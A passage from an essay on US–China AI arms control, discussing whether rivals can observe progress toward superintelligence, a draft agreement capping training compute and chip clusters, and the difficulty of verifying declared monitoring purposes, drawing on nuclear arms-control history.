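Deterrence by sabotage requires each government to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can know this. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than competing American models. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it, and they would have to watch many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spies who learn how close a rival is may also learn how to reach superintelligence first.

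Arnold describes two possible mistakes. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

Nuclear weapons gave clearer signs than AI does. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that the United States and Britain detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 with aircraft that carried paper filters to collect radioactive dust. He expects no equivalent for superintelligence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers are studying what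 happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce findings that all experts would accept.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals, and that the proposals include inspections to improve it. They say that most projections allow months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to notice. They also do not think deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states will not accept verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one.

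This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it is less convincing as a defence of the remedy, because a standing threat of sabotage makes every misreading more dangerous. A Chinese planner who disbelieves American assurances about interceptors can respond by building missiles over ten years, which mainly feeds an arms race. If the same planner disbelieves assurances about an AI project and expects it to succeed within months, China may have time for little except an attack, which could give it an incentive to strike first.

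### An agreement that openly constrains developers

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not claim a narrow purpose for their draft agreement. They believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction whoever builds it, so the agreement treats the leading developers as the main danger. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored, and larger runs would be banned.

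To prevent secret training, the proposal would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 18 days to reach the training threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. One hidden cluster within the limit could therefore do little, though someone might try to link several.

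Governments would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues do not want to depend on voluntary declarations, since the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Each country could check the other using its own intelligence as well as the coalition's inspectors.

A limit on computing would become less effective as training methods improved. According to an estimate cited in the proposal, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. By its estimate, thousands or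 tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse some of the new powers. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US-China incident channel could be an early measure of this kind, although it sets no limits.

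The draft makes clear whom it constrains, so developers know whether they are covered. But developers and governments would still worry about what inspectors might do with their secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike and often rely on the same systems, so a check thorough enough to verify a limit would expose too much. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of an AI model might need to see its algorithms and training data. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that requires military AI to use distinct hardware or carry identifiable markers.

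Their objection applies more strongly to inspecting models than to counting chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and separate from industry, and biotechnology, which is neither. He also considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, without limiting their size, so that each would have warning of what the other was building.

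Daley expects even this to cause political trouble, as nuclear inspections did. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Scientists could not settle the number because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

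With AI, he fears that secrecy and demands for inspection will reinforce each other. A government afraid of spying would restrict the data it provides, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records.

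He proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers have reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but no one has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Where it did work, the rival could check that the owner was keeping to its scope statement, which American assurances on missile defence did not allow.

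### Where AI rivalry differs

Nuclear rivals live with mutual vulnerability largely because they cannot escape it. Mueller attributes this to the physics that makes missile defence hard, rather than to any American wish to remain vulnerable. AI rivals may hope to escape such vulnerability. Daley points out that a state with a lead it expects to last has little reason to give its rival warning. Any promises the leader had made would also be hard to enforce once it no longer had to fear anyone. Delaney mentions one possible remedy, building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.

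The prospect of a decisive lead therefore makes a scope statement less credible, because a state could gain so much by breaking it. How much less credible depends on how decisive the lead would be. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will not end nuclear vulnerability. A defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep command systems off networks, and an attacker cannot rehearse a perfect first strike. If Fearon is right, a state that wrongly trusted a rival's assurance would still have its deterrent, so it could accept such an assurance without being nearly certain it was true.

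A declared purpose is also less credible for software, because the owner can change the software quickly. At Krasnoyarsk, Washington cared about the years of warning it would have before Moscow could build a radar network. A new version of a monitoring program could reach every chip within a day and would not appear in a satellite photograph. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to let states convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months.

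Governments can make technologies easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put missiles in hardened silos and kept space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. This difference arose without a treaty. But silos take years to build, whereas a distinction that exists only in code can disappear quickly. For a claim that monitoring software has a limited purpose to be as credible as the same claim about a radar, states would need to share control of updates or physically limit the hardware.

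Private companies hold much of the data needed to monitor AI, which affects domestic and foreign audiences differently. A chipmaker or cloud provider that would lose customers by handing over too much data has a reason to hold its own government to the declared purpose of the monitoring. That may make the purpose a little more credible to domestic AI developers, unless the company collecting the data also competes with them.

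A foreign rival will care more about whether the government can force the company to cooperate. Rehman notes that in a war with China, the United States could use emergency powers to make AI companies support its military. Arnold observes in AI Frontiers that leading Chinese firms must assist their government at any time. Private control therefore makes the statement somewhat less credible to a foreign rival, because either the government or the company can break it. Rehman also worries that governments may not know what their own companies have developed. An official could then give an honest assurance that is wrong, as Sankaran found with improvements in missile defence.

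Mutual monitoring can reassure both sides in a way that mutual missile defence cannot. If China built a missile shield as large as America's, both countries would have more reason to doubt their ability to retaliate. If both opened their data centres to the same checks, each would gain some reassurance and could respond in kind if the other misused its access. This makes a declared limit on monitoring more credible, because a government that widened the purpose of its monitoring would have to expect the other to do the same.

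Equal rules may have unequal effects. The country with the better AI models has more to lose from a leak, and a closed society gives up more secrecy than an open one, as Coe and Vaynman's model implies. Reciprocity also restrains a government less if it plans to leave the agreement soon, because the other side cannot take back what it has already revealed. Daley adds that a state has to consider what future AI systems might infer from records it hands over today.

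Major developers may also want protection from the misuse that monitoring is supposed to catch. A Chinese company loses nothing when an American one stops a terrorist from designing a pathogen, and both have reason to fear criminals who steal their models. Fearon thinks the main danger from advanced AI is that it will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which would threaten every government. The more governments share that fear, the more plausible it is that a government that says it monitors AI to prevent such misuse is telling the truth.

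A rival that also wants to catch terrorists may still object to the United States doing all the monitoring. But this shared interest makes it possible to test a government's declared purpose in a way that missile defence never did. Passing its findings to the rival and accepting the same monitoring of its own developers would be tolerable for a government that only wants to catch terrorists, but much harder for one that secretly wants to hold the rival back. The test would be hardest to apply when the monitoring catches a thief who works for the rival's own intelligence service.
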